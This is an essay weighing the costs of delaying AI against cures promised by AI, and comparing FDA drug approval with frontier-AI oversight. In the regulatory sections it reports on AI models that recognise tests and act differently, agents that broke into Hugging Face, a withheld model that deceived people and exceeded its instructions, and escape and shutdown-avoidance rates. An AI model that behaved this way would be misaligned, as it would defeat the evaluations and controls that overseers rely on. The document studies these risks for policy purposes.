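Counting years of life makes a large difference if the cures are ordinary. Most people who die in a given year are old, and a cure for one disease might give them ten more years before they died of another, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. But if AI defeated ageing, as Bostrom assumes, an 80-year-old would have as much to gain as a child, and the threshold would return to 0.76 points.

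Counting future people lowers the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a delay. At about 132 million births a year, another 13 billion people or so will be born in the next century, and extinction would prevent all of those lives. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, including in other solar systems, and concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The stars will last for billions of years, so even a delay that long would waste only a small part of what humanity could have.

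The last row reflects an objection to a proposed ban on superintelligence, made in a July 2026 article in Persuasion. The article concedes that AI could be used to design a deadly virus, but argues that it could also help to develop a vaccine against every such virus, and might protect people from asteroids or a collapse of the food supply. Hampering AI could then leave humanity more exposed. The point is fair but has only a modest effect unless the other risks are large.

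The real death rate is also much lower than the 2.5 per cent a year in Bostrom's timing model, so fewer people would die during a short wait than his model implies. Suppose safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. With today's death rate in his formula, launching becomes the best choice once the risk falls to about 6 per cent, rather than 18.6 per cent.

Amodei saw little sense in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to show the problems that worried him. Studying them would have been like trying to learn about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A two-year delay would lead to the deaths of at most about 1.5 per cent of the people alive. His argument depends on how many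 percentage points of risk the delay would remove, but he doesn't give that number.

### How much risk would growth justify?

In his 2024 paper "The A.I. Dilemma", the Stanford economist Charles Jones compared the benefits of AI with the risk of extinction. In his simplest example, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. A planner decides how many years to run the AI before switching it off for good. People then keep their new wealth, and the danger ends.

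One more year with the AI adds 10 per cent to consumption and takes away 1 per cent of everyone's expected future. The two balance when a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year. In symbols, the planner stops when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ,

where u(c) is the value of a year lived at consumption c, u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Jones starts from a year of life worth six times annual consumption, roughly in line with what people in rich countries pay to avoid small risks of death. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for another purchase. How quickly it rises depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value.

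| Value of doubling consumption again | Years the AI runs | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the previous doubling | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

The growth rate and the danger are the same in every row. Someone who thinks a tenth car is nearly as good as a first should accept a one in three chance of extinction, while someone for whom extra goods soon add little should accept only a few per cent. Many economists find the lower two rows more realistic.

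Medicine changes this result because a planner will tolerate far more risk if AI lowers mortality, as Bostrom also notes in his summary of Jones's paper. Extra consumption quickly loses its value, but an extra year of life is worth nearly as much as the one before. Suppose AI cut the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to half a per cent, and people valued each later year 1 per cent less than the year before it. A life would then be worth a third more than it is now, and people could accept a single 25 per cent risk of extinction to get that gain, even if they became no richer. So the economic case for taking a large risk depends mostly on the promised cures.

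In a second paper, published in 2025, Jones used the response to COVID-19 to reason about how much people should spend to make AI safer. He estimated that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its national income, mainly through lost economic activity, in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of the population. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at around 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about 100,000 dollars per person, more than a year's national income per head. After allowing for the chance that the money would achieve little, Jones found that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year was justified in most of his cases, even without counting future generations. One per cent of United States national income is close to 300 billion dollars.

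*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which draws on Jones's earlier paper, also considers a planner who can accept extinction risk in exchange for growth. It finds that reducing even a low risk is worth a great deal, and that the world spends alarmingly little on AI safety.

The COVID-19 comparison is itself a medical analogy, and it assumes that the response to the pandemic was about right. Prasad thinks that school closures and mandates did more damage than the virus, so he would regard the 4 per cent as overspending. Jones's calculation from the value of preventing a death doesn't rely on that assumption, and it supports the same conclusion. Neither calculation shows that a pause is the best way to spend the money, since a country could instead pay for safety research while AI development continued.

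### Would superintelligence cure cancer?

Most of the numbers so far are based on the assumption that the cures depend on superintelligence. According to Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, if superintelligence can cure cancer, then anyone who wants to slow it down is in effect letting people die. The physician Emilia Javorsky denies the premise. She works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, so her employer has a stake in the answer, as Amodei's company does.

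Javorsky's *AI vs Cancer*, a spoken version of her 2026 essay, covers both what AI can do for cancer research and where the promises go too far. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* summarises her thesis that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a shortage of intelligence does. Two of her examples are problems that a smarter chemist would not have solved. Doctors must use a new antibiotic sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so the company that develops it can't sell much. Tanespimycin, a cancer drug, was difficult to make and had little time left on its patent, so further investment was hard to justify.

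The AI researcher Gary Marcus quotes both examples with approval. In *F Cancer*, an essay in memory of his mother, he calls Amodei's hopes of doubling the human lifespan within a decade "deluded". But he thinks Javorsky underrates the importance of better algorithms. He quotes the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who said that current models were not particularly good at biology or chemistry because they had learned from human language. Marcus wants AI that reasons much better about those subjects as soon as possible, so he is closer to Amodei than to Javorsky on whether better AI would bring cures forward.

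AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows both how much AI can speed up research and why some research is harder to speed up. In 2021, DeepMind released predicted structures for every human protein. Researchers had needed about 50 years to work out half of them by hand. Transformer points out that AlphaFold had a large, clean set of known structures to learn from and a clear idea of what a right answer looked like. Cancer research has neither, because cancer is more than 200 diseases, researchers usually kill a cell when they measure what is inside it, and it takes five years to find out whether a patient will stay well for five years.

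Amodei suggested in an interview that better drugs might cut trials to a year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, answers that a lack of intelligence rarely holds up progress. Testing a drug that is more likely to work still takes just as long, unless doctors can trust an early sign such as a blood test result. AI might help to find such signs, but only by learning from full-length trials.

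Prasad adds a list of failed medical promises. Francis Collins, who led the US part of the Human Genome Project, predicted that by 2015 doctors would use genetics to choose a patient's blood pressure pill. Prasad also remembers hearing that bone marrow transplants had cured kidney cancer, and that CAR-T, a treatment with modified immune cells, would by now have stopped most solid tumours. US regulators have not approved CAR-T for any solid tumour. Prasad says Judah Folkman, who tried to starve tumours of their blood supply, promised to cure all cancer. But the best-known version of that promise came from the biologist James Watson in a 1998 newspaper interview, and Watson disputed the wording.

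Like GZERO Media's list of false alarms, Prasad's list contains only cases that suit his conclusion. Several of his examples also produced something useful. Folkman's idea led to drugs that prolong some patients' lives, and CAR-T has saved people with blood cancers. If AI follows the same pattern, people will die because of a year's delay, but far fewer than 62 million. Prasad also doubts that success in mathematics is good evidence of success in biology, which is a reasonable warning to anyone who expects AI to cure cancer because of its recent proofs.

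### The optimists' reply

AI-designed drugs are already in trials, with mixed results. A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed the first stage, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. Four of 10 had passed the second stage, which tests whether a drug seems to work, about the average rate. The samples are small, but they suggest that AI has become good at designing safe molecules and is not yet better than people at predicting which ones will help.

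Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a 71-patient trial reported in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the result needs to be confirmed in a larger trial. In December 2025, the drug company Takeda reported success in two final-stage trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists found with the help of physics simulations and machine learning.

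Even so, no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market when Transformer reviewed the field in 2026. Machine learning was only one of the tools used to develop a Moderna cancer vaccine that some people in Silicon Valley credited to AI, and the vaccine's human trials began before ChatGPT existed. Amodei has admitted that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they haven't yet delivered on their big promises.

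Optimists also have a good answer to the argument about bottlenecks, which is that the starting date still matters even when trials are slow. If superintelligence found a drug that then needed eight years of testing, a one-year pause would still delay the drug by a year. One defender of *The costs of caution* argued in the comments that a few years of trials would hardly matter if AI in 2035 led to a cancer cure in 2040 that would otherwise have come in 2200.

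This reply works when the slow steps have to wait for the AI, but not when they can go on without it. Suppose a cure needs ten years of patient data, and researchers could start collecting it today. If a pause moves superintelligence from year five to year six, the cure still comes after year ten, so the pause doesn't delay it. Javorsky and Transformer describe both kinds of delay. Trials of a new drug have to wait for the drug, but hospitals could improve their records and laboratories could collect better data during a pause.

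Governments could also shorten the later steps. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for both the power to block dangerous AI models and faster approval of medicines. A drug candidate typically spends 7 to 8 years in the regulatory process in the United States and Europe. He wants regulators to accept AI simulations in place of some tests once the simulations prove reliable. If reforms saved two years, they could offset the delay that a two-year AI slowdown would cause to AI-designed drugs. An opponent of the slowdown could answer that governments should make the reforms without slowing AI, so that patients get the drugs two years earlier.

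### Cures from specialised AI

Several readers of *The costs of caution* concluded that society could keep developing AI for medicine while slowing down the general systems that might escape human control. AlphaFold, for example, could predict protein structures without being able to write essays or run a company. Any benefit that specialised AI still delivers on schedule shouldn't be counted as a loss from delay. If specialised AI could prevent half of the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, the threshold for a year's pause would fall by half.

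One objection is that medical AI can be dangerous too. Another reader warned that a model as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language would already threaten civilisation. This is a reason to strictly control biological models, but it doesn't make superintelligence any safer. A stronger objection is that the hardest medical problems may need AI with general ability. A system that plans experiments, reads the literature, directs laboratory robots and deals with regulators starts to resemble the AI that people want to slow down. Nobody knows how much of medicine narrower tools could handle, and the answer probably varies by disease.

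Eric Kelsic, who runs a biotechnology company, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer but will be a critical part of how people cure it. If he is right, a pause on the most advanced models would slow some cures but not others.

Many of today's deaths could be prevented without new science. About five million children under five die each year, most from causes that doctors in rich countries can already prevent or treat. A reader of *The costs of caution* asked why companies that own a superintelligence would look after the poor when existing cures don't reach them. AI might make treatment cheap enough to change this, but governments and donors could save many of those children now, whether or not AI development is paused.

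### Late cures and people who died waiting

American patients eventually got the medicines that British patients had taken years before, and from then on they benefited just as much. Similarly, if governments slowed AI for two years and then found that the danger was small, they could let companies speed up again, and the cures would be two years late. Drug officials can also correct the mistake of approving a product too soon, as they did with the rotavirus vaccine. With superintelligence, a society could recover from waiting too long but not from extinction. This favours waiting when the evidence is poor but improving.

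A population can recover from a delay, but for a patient who dies during it, the loss is as final as extinction. The people closest to this loss disagree about whether to slow AI. Cason objected to a moratorium on behalf of the dying. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. She has written that she will wait "a little longer for a cure" if it lets people approach AI more carefully. A reader of *The costs of caution* who had thought about the question while his wife was dying also favored caution.

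Pierson agreed to wait a little longer, but a delay can last much longer than people intended. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty without an end date, though Bostrom thinks they would eventually want somebody to build superintelligence. A cure that came after 50 years would still help later generations, but most of today's adults would be dead. A patient with one year to live would miss the cure even if the pause lasted only two years.

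## Should an AI system have to pass tests like those for a new drug?

Patients wait years for a new drug because the law requires its manufacturer to test it first. Geoffrey Hinton wants AI companies to face a similar requirement. Entrepreneur notes that each company now decides for itself whether a model has done well enough in internal tests. Hinton would give that decision to an outside regulator. He doesn't want to stop AI development, and Financial Express points out that his comparison fits this view, since medicines can do enormous good and still need extensive testing.

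The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an FDA-style regulator in his 2017 article "An FDA for Algorithms." In May 2023, Gary Marcus told a US Senate committee that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before wide release, and at the same hearing Sam Altman suggested a new agency to license the most capable systems. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues for such a regulator because voluntary promises are weak and companies had already broken some of them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more cautious, concluding that the FDA is most useful as a source of lessons, not as a model to copy.

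### How the United States approves a drug

A company first tests a new drug in laboratory and animal studies. Before testing it in people, the company must send the FDA the results and its plan for the trial. The FDA then has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, and an ethics board has approved the plan, the trial can start.

Human trials normally have three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, starting with a low dose and raising it to learn what the body tolerates. In Phase 2, up to several hundred patients with the disease take it, which gives a first indication of whether it works. Phase 3 usually involves 300 to 3,000 patients. Researchers assign them at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. About one in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 reaches the market.

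The company then applies to sell the drug. FDA staff examine the data themselves and usually aim to decide within 10 months, or 6 if the drug may offer a major improvement. The company must show that the drug is safe enough for its intended use and provide "substantial evidence" that it works, normally from two well-controlled trials. The FDA must also approve the label, which gives the permitted uses, the dose and the warnings.

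Trials of a few thousand people miss rare side effects, so monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale. Companies must tell the FDA within 15 days about any side effect that is serious and unexpected. The agency can demand new warnings or further studies, or withdraw its approval.

### What thalidomide changed

In 1938, after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid killed more than 100 people, Congress first required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But an application to sell a drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

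In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor. Each time the deadline approached, she asked for more evidence, which restarted the review period. She was still asking in November 1961, when doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects and its German maker withdrew it. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide.

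Thalidomide still harmed some Americans. Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors to try on their patients, as the law then allowed, and nearly 20,000 people took them. The FDA later counted 17 affected babies in the United States, some of whose mothers had got the drug abroad.

Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendment. From then on, the FDA had to approve a drug before it could go on sale, and a missed deadline no longer counted as approval. Companies had to prove that their drugs worked, and researchers had to get consent from people in trials. The FDA also gained much more control over testing on humans.

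Hinton's lesson from thalidomide, that companies shouldn't release first and face lawsuits later, is therefore a little too simple for the United States. The country already had a rule against releasing first, and it worked because one official was stubborn. The new lessons, both relevant to AI, were that safety shouldn't depend on a regulator beating a deadline and that the testing itself needs supervision.

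The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with the thalidomide disaster, since the drug worked well as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been campaigning against overpriced and useless drugs since 1959, and the scandal won him the votes. Governments often wait for a disaster before they act. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher think that acting only after a disaster may be too late with AI.

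### The same steps for an AI model

The table pairs the steps of drug approval with the closest counterparts that exist, or that companies have proposed, for the most capable AI models, known as frontier models.

| Drug approval | Nearest equivalent for a frontier model | Who decides about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | Smaller training runs and tests on weaker models | The company |
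| Permission before the first human dose | OpenAI's proposed safety documentation before a training run continues | The company |
| Phases 1 and 2 | Tests on sealed-off computers, then use by the company's own staff | The company |
| Phase 3, with a comparison group | No close equivalent | Nobody |
| Approval for sale | None in the United States | The company |
| A label that the FDA approves | A system card, which describes the model's abilities, limits and test results | The company |
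| Monitoring and withdrawal | Monitoring of use, incident reports and occasional government orders | The company and the government |

OpenAI made its proposal on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

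OpenAI's guidelines are closer to permission before the first human dose than to permission to sell, because they apply while the company is still making the product. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says they don't cover release, or even use inside the company. The guidelines use safety cases, which are common in aviation and nuclear power. Engineers in those fields argue from the design and its safeguards, while a drug maker has to run trials of a prescribed kind. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and calls them an aspiration.

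By November OpenAI had a process that looks more like the phases of a drug trial. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated computer systems, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI's advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. A drug company's internal committees, by contrast, can't approve its drugs.

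Researchers in a Phase 1 drug trial start with a small dose, and OpenAI has done something comparable. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company held back its largest planned run in August while it studied smaller ones. However, increasing a dose carefully requires measuring it, and AI has no unit of capability comparable to the milligram, which is the same in every laboratory.

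Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores.

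### A product without a stated use

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses. Thalidomide, which Kelsey kept off the market, has been sold in the United States since 1998 for a different use, treating a complication of leprosy, and doctors now also use it against a blood cancer. Patients who could become pregnant must use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests.

Unlike a drug, a general AI model has no list of specific uses. The same model may write poems and search for flaws in a bank's software. In "An FDA for AI?" (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would fit AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to approve the model alone, the model with its tools, or each application that other companies build on it. More training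 can also change a model after approval.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because drug approval already allows for unforeseen uses. American doctors may prescribe a drug for purposes the FDA never approved, and about a fifth of prescriptions are of this kind. A regulator could also attach conditions to a model, as the FDA did with thalidomide, and limit the model's most dangerous abilities to vetted users. The FDA already regulates AI products that have a stated medical use. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for considering approval rules for frontier AI, says the agency had approved more than 800 medical devices with AI by May 2024.

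A regulator can test a general model for its worst uses instead of its intended ones. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would have developers test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. This kind of safety test doesn't require a complete list of uses, but it doesn't measure the model's benefits.

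### Tests that a model can recognise

A drug molecule has the same effect whether or not a regulator is watching, but AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often this happens and set a level at which it blocks further progress.

Patients who know they are getting the real drug tend to report feeling better, so drug researchers hide from patients which pill they are getting. With AI, testers would have to hide the test from the AI system itself. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers will measure too low a rate of bad behaviour. More tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

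Cars are a closer comparison than drugs for AI systems that can recognize when they are being tested. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators kept testing cars but began to rely more on measurements from ordinary driving. AI developers can similarly disguise tests as ordinary work, read a model's written reasoning and watch how it behaves in use. None of these methods is fully reliable, and OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. If a model can recognize tests, there is good reason to distrust a clean result, but a bad result is still informative. For example, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model sometimes deceived people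 and exceeded its instructions.

### A side effect that can happen only once

If a harm doesn't occur in a drug trial, the trial sets only a rough upper limit on its rate. AI developers can set a much lower limit because running a model 10,000 times is much easier than recruiting 10,000 patients. The limit can be estimated by dividing three by the number of trials, so 10,000 runs in which a model never escapes its restrictions suggest that it does so in fewer than 3 runs out of 10,000.

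Even a rate just below that limit may be far too high. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it would mean almost 300 escapes a day. Developers would need about 3 million clean runs before they could expect no more than one escape a day, and the runs would have to resemble real use.

No number of test runs can establish the rate of a worldwide catastrophe. Failures also may not be independent, because copies of a model share the same flaws and can communicate, whereas one patient's bad reaction doesn't cause another's. Carpenter and Ezell say the comparison with drugs is weak both where nobody can assign odds to the harm and where risks spread from one place to another.

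The best reply is that regulators could look for early signs of catastrophe, such as attempts to avoid shutdown or the ability to help design a pathogen. The FDA often accepts indirect evidence like this. For example, it approves drugs that lower blood pressure without waiting to count the strokes they prevent.

Early signs can mislead, though. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors encainide and flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats, which they took to be a warning of sudden death. A trial then found that 7.7 per cent of patients on the drugs had died, compared with 3.0 per cent on a placebo. Researchers discovered the mistake because they could count deaths. If an early sign of AI catastrophe proved unreliable, there might be no later trial to correct it. Tests for early signs can therefore give a regulator reasons to stop a model, but weaker grounds for declaring one safe.

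### Harm before release

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the same month, describes a different model built for long tasks. When a few employees used it, it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. A month later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

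Drugs can also harm outsiders before release. Merrell's unapproved thalidomide tablets harmed American babies, who had not volunteered for anything. Congress responded by strengthening control over trials as well as sales. The drug comparison therefore includes checks at earlier stages, as long as people use the whole approval process and not only its last step.

Mark and Scher treat the FDA as a model because drug makers deal with it at every stage of development, though they prefer aviation as the model for certification and nuclear power as the model for preventing accidents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual approach in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need permission to start. The paper compares this to the permission that some dangerous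 biological experiments and rocket launches already need. Those comparisons reflect the danger to outsiders better than a drug trial does, since a falling rocket can hit someone who had nothing to do with the launch.

### Who would pay, and who would wait

Hinton's billion dollars is a fair figure for developing a drug, but not for convincing the FDA about it. A 2020 study by Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated the median cost of bringing a drug to market at $985 million, including the cost of failed drugs and of tying up investors' money for years. AI tests would have different costs because they involve computers and specialists rather than the thousands of patients in a drug trial.

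Any large fixed cost still favours big companies. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha describes how safety rules can protect established firms, which can afford lawyers, auditors and former regulators, while smaller firms face the cost of compliance without that help. Drug regulation provides some evidence for this. A 1990 study by the economist Lacy Thomas found that FDA rules had badly damaged the research productivity of small drug companies, while large ones suffered much less and gained sales from the weaker competition.

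A high threshold would exempt most small firms from testing. Anthropic's framework applies only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. For a developer earning just over $500 million, a billion-dollar approval process would still cost about two years' AI revenue, so regulators would have to keep the tests much cheaper than drug trials.

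Large companies could also choose lenient examiners, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping." It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Drug makers pay for their own trials and contribute to the FDA's budget, so payment alone doesn't make a review worthless. But Merrell couldn't pick a more lenient reviewer than Kelsey, because drug makers don't choose their FDA reviewers.

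One objection to such tests is that delaying an AI system's release may lead to deaths, as slow drug approval does. Another is that a slow regulator may be useless when the technology changes quickly. As Amodei notes, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years, about half the time that a drug candidate typically spends in the regulatory process. However, drug trials are slow largely because researchers have to wait to see how a drug affects patients' bodies. AI tests can be faster, although testing a model built for long tasks still takes a long time.

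Setting up the regulator may take longer than the tests. Mark and Scher think US courts would probably accept an approval system for AI, but only if Congress passed a new law authorising it, and they worry that the ordinary procedures for writing federal rules are too slow. Hinton guesses that "we have a year or two before everything gets much worse". If he is right, an agency that took five years to write its rules would finish them after things had already got much worse.

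Amodei lists drugs among the good comparisons for AI but wants to copy the FAA, an understandable choice because aviation authorities can ground a plane quickly and have clear technical standards. But engineers can predict a good deal about an aircraft from its design, while pharmacologists often can't predict from a molecule what it will do in a patient. AI developers are in much the same position as pharmacologists, so the FDA is the better guide to what evidence a regulator should demand.

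### What would it mean for an AI model to work?

A drug that causes nausea and hair loss may be acceptable for treating cancer but not a cold, so the FDA can't judge a drug's safety without considering its benefits. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that regulators should likewise judge the safety and effectiveness of AI together. It criticizes AI policy for concentrating on risk and paying too little attention to whether the products work.

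There is no agreed measure of how effective a general AI model is. One option is to test the specific claims a company makes, so a firm that promised faster drug discovery would have to show that its model speeds it up. Another is to compare a new model with the one already on sale and ask whether its additional benefits justify its additional dangers. Neither option would produce a single score for effectiveness, but there is also no single score that covers both cancer drugs and headache pills.

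AI regulation could benefit from adopting only part of the FDA's system. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* explains that review before sale puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, whereas enforcement after the fact often comes too late and depends on officials with few resources. Experts on the FDA and AI judged in an earlier AI Now Institute memo, *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation?*, that even the agency's record-keeping requirements would greatly improve on current practice. Good records would also help regulators enforce the law after something went wrong.

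### The law in late 2026

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A technical standard from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and for the model to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample from it. The standard also limits how often the model may refuse questions it should answer, which is a crude test of usefulness. The questions mostly concern forbidden content, including political content, and have little to do with losing control of a model.

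The European Union requires developers of the most capable general models to test them, reduce serious risks and notify the European Commission. The Commission can restrict or recall a model, but it doesn't approve models before release. California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* lists the law's main requirements, including published safety policies and reports of incidents within 15 days. Drug companies also have 15 days to report serious and unexpected side effects.

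The United States does not require federal approval for AI models. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly rules out using that system for mandatory licensing. The government can still restrict models in other ways. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models from 12 June until the end of the month. This was more like an emergency drug recall than a decision on a new drug application.

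Since 1962, a drug has stayed off the market if the FDA does nothing. Most of the federal proposals for AI would have the opposite result:

| Measure | Check on the model | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | The company can release it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety plans, outside review and emergency orders to suspend a model | The company can release it |
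| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Outside evaluation, and suspension if a federal judge orders it | The company can release it |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | Review by the National Security Agency (NSA) for 30 days, or 60 with an extension | The company can release it after the deadline |
| US drug law since 1962 | Trials and FDA review | The company can't sell the drug |

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to drug approval. Developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA before release and would generally have to follow its recommendations. But if the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, just as companies could sell a new drug before 1962 if the FDA missed its deadline. The longest NSA review would last 60 days, the same period that Frances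 Kelsey kept restarting when she reviewed thalidomide for the FDA.

An older Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would also make testing compulsory. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for tests before release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says their bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

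In June, Anthropic and OpenAI published different proposals for who could stop a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic proposed giving the government this power, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. By October, Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

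Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. Zeteo, a left-leaning news outlet, accuses Anthropic of thinking that a model should be allowed to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. That description of the company's view is unfair, because the threshold limits one government power and doesn't make the deaths lawful. Anthropic also didn't invent the number. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a House draft from June used the same figures to define the risks that companies must plan for and disclose. Using them to limit what the government can block is a much bigger step.

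If a product has 100 million users, a harm that affects one user in a million affects 100 people, which is above the threshold of 50 in Anthropic's draft. The requirements that the harm be "imminent" and that the government persuade a judge are harder to meet. A drug maker has to show that its product is safe, while under the draft the government has to show that a model is dangerous. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

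Congress had not passed a federal AI law when Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors, was rewriting the bill to add audits and disclosure for AI that helps build its successors. The reported changes would not make companies wait for approval before releasing a model.

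## What makes an argument by analogy strong, and is that what persuades people?

Several steps of drug approval fit AI badly, because a general model has no stated use and may recognise when it is being tested. Those differences don't affect Hinton's point about who should carry the burden of proof. Philosophers have spent decades trying to explain why some differences ruin an argument by analogy and others don't matter.

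Counting likenesses and subtracting differences doesn't measure the strength of an analogy, because a likeness helps only if it bears on the conclusion. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of equal length do, because the shared rules have nothing to do with gathering.

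Bartha writes that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for arguments by analogy. Bartha (2020) also grants this to his critic John Norton, who thinks each analogy depends on facts particular to its subject. In a review of Bartha's 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran observes that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, so people use them when they don't yet understand a subject well enough for anything better. Superintelligence is one such subject.

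### Hesse on causes

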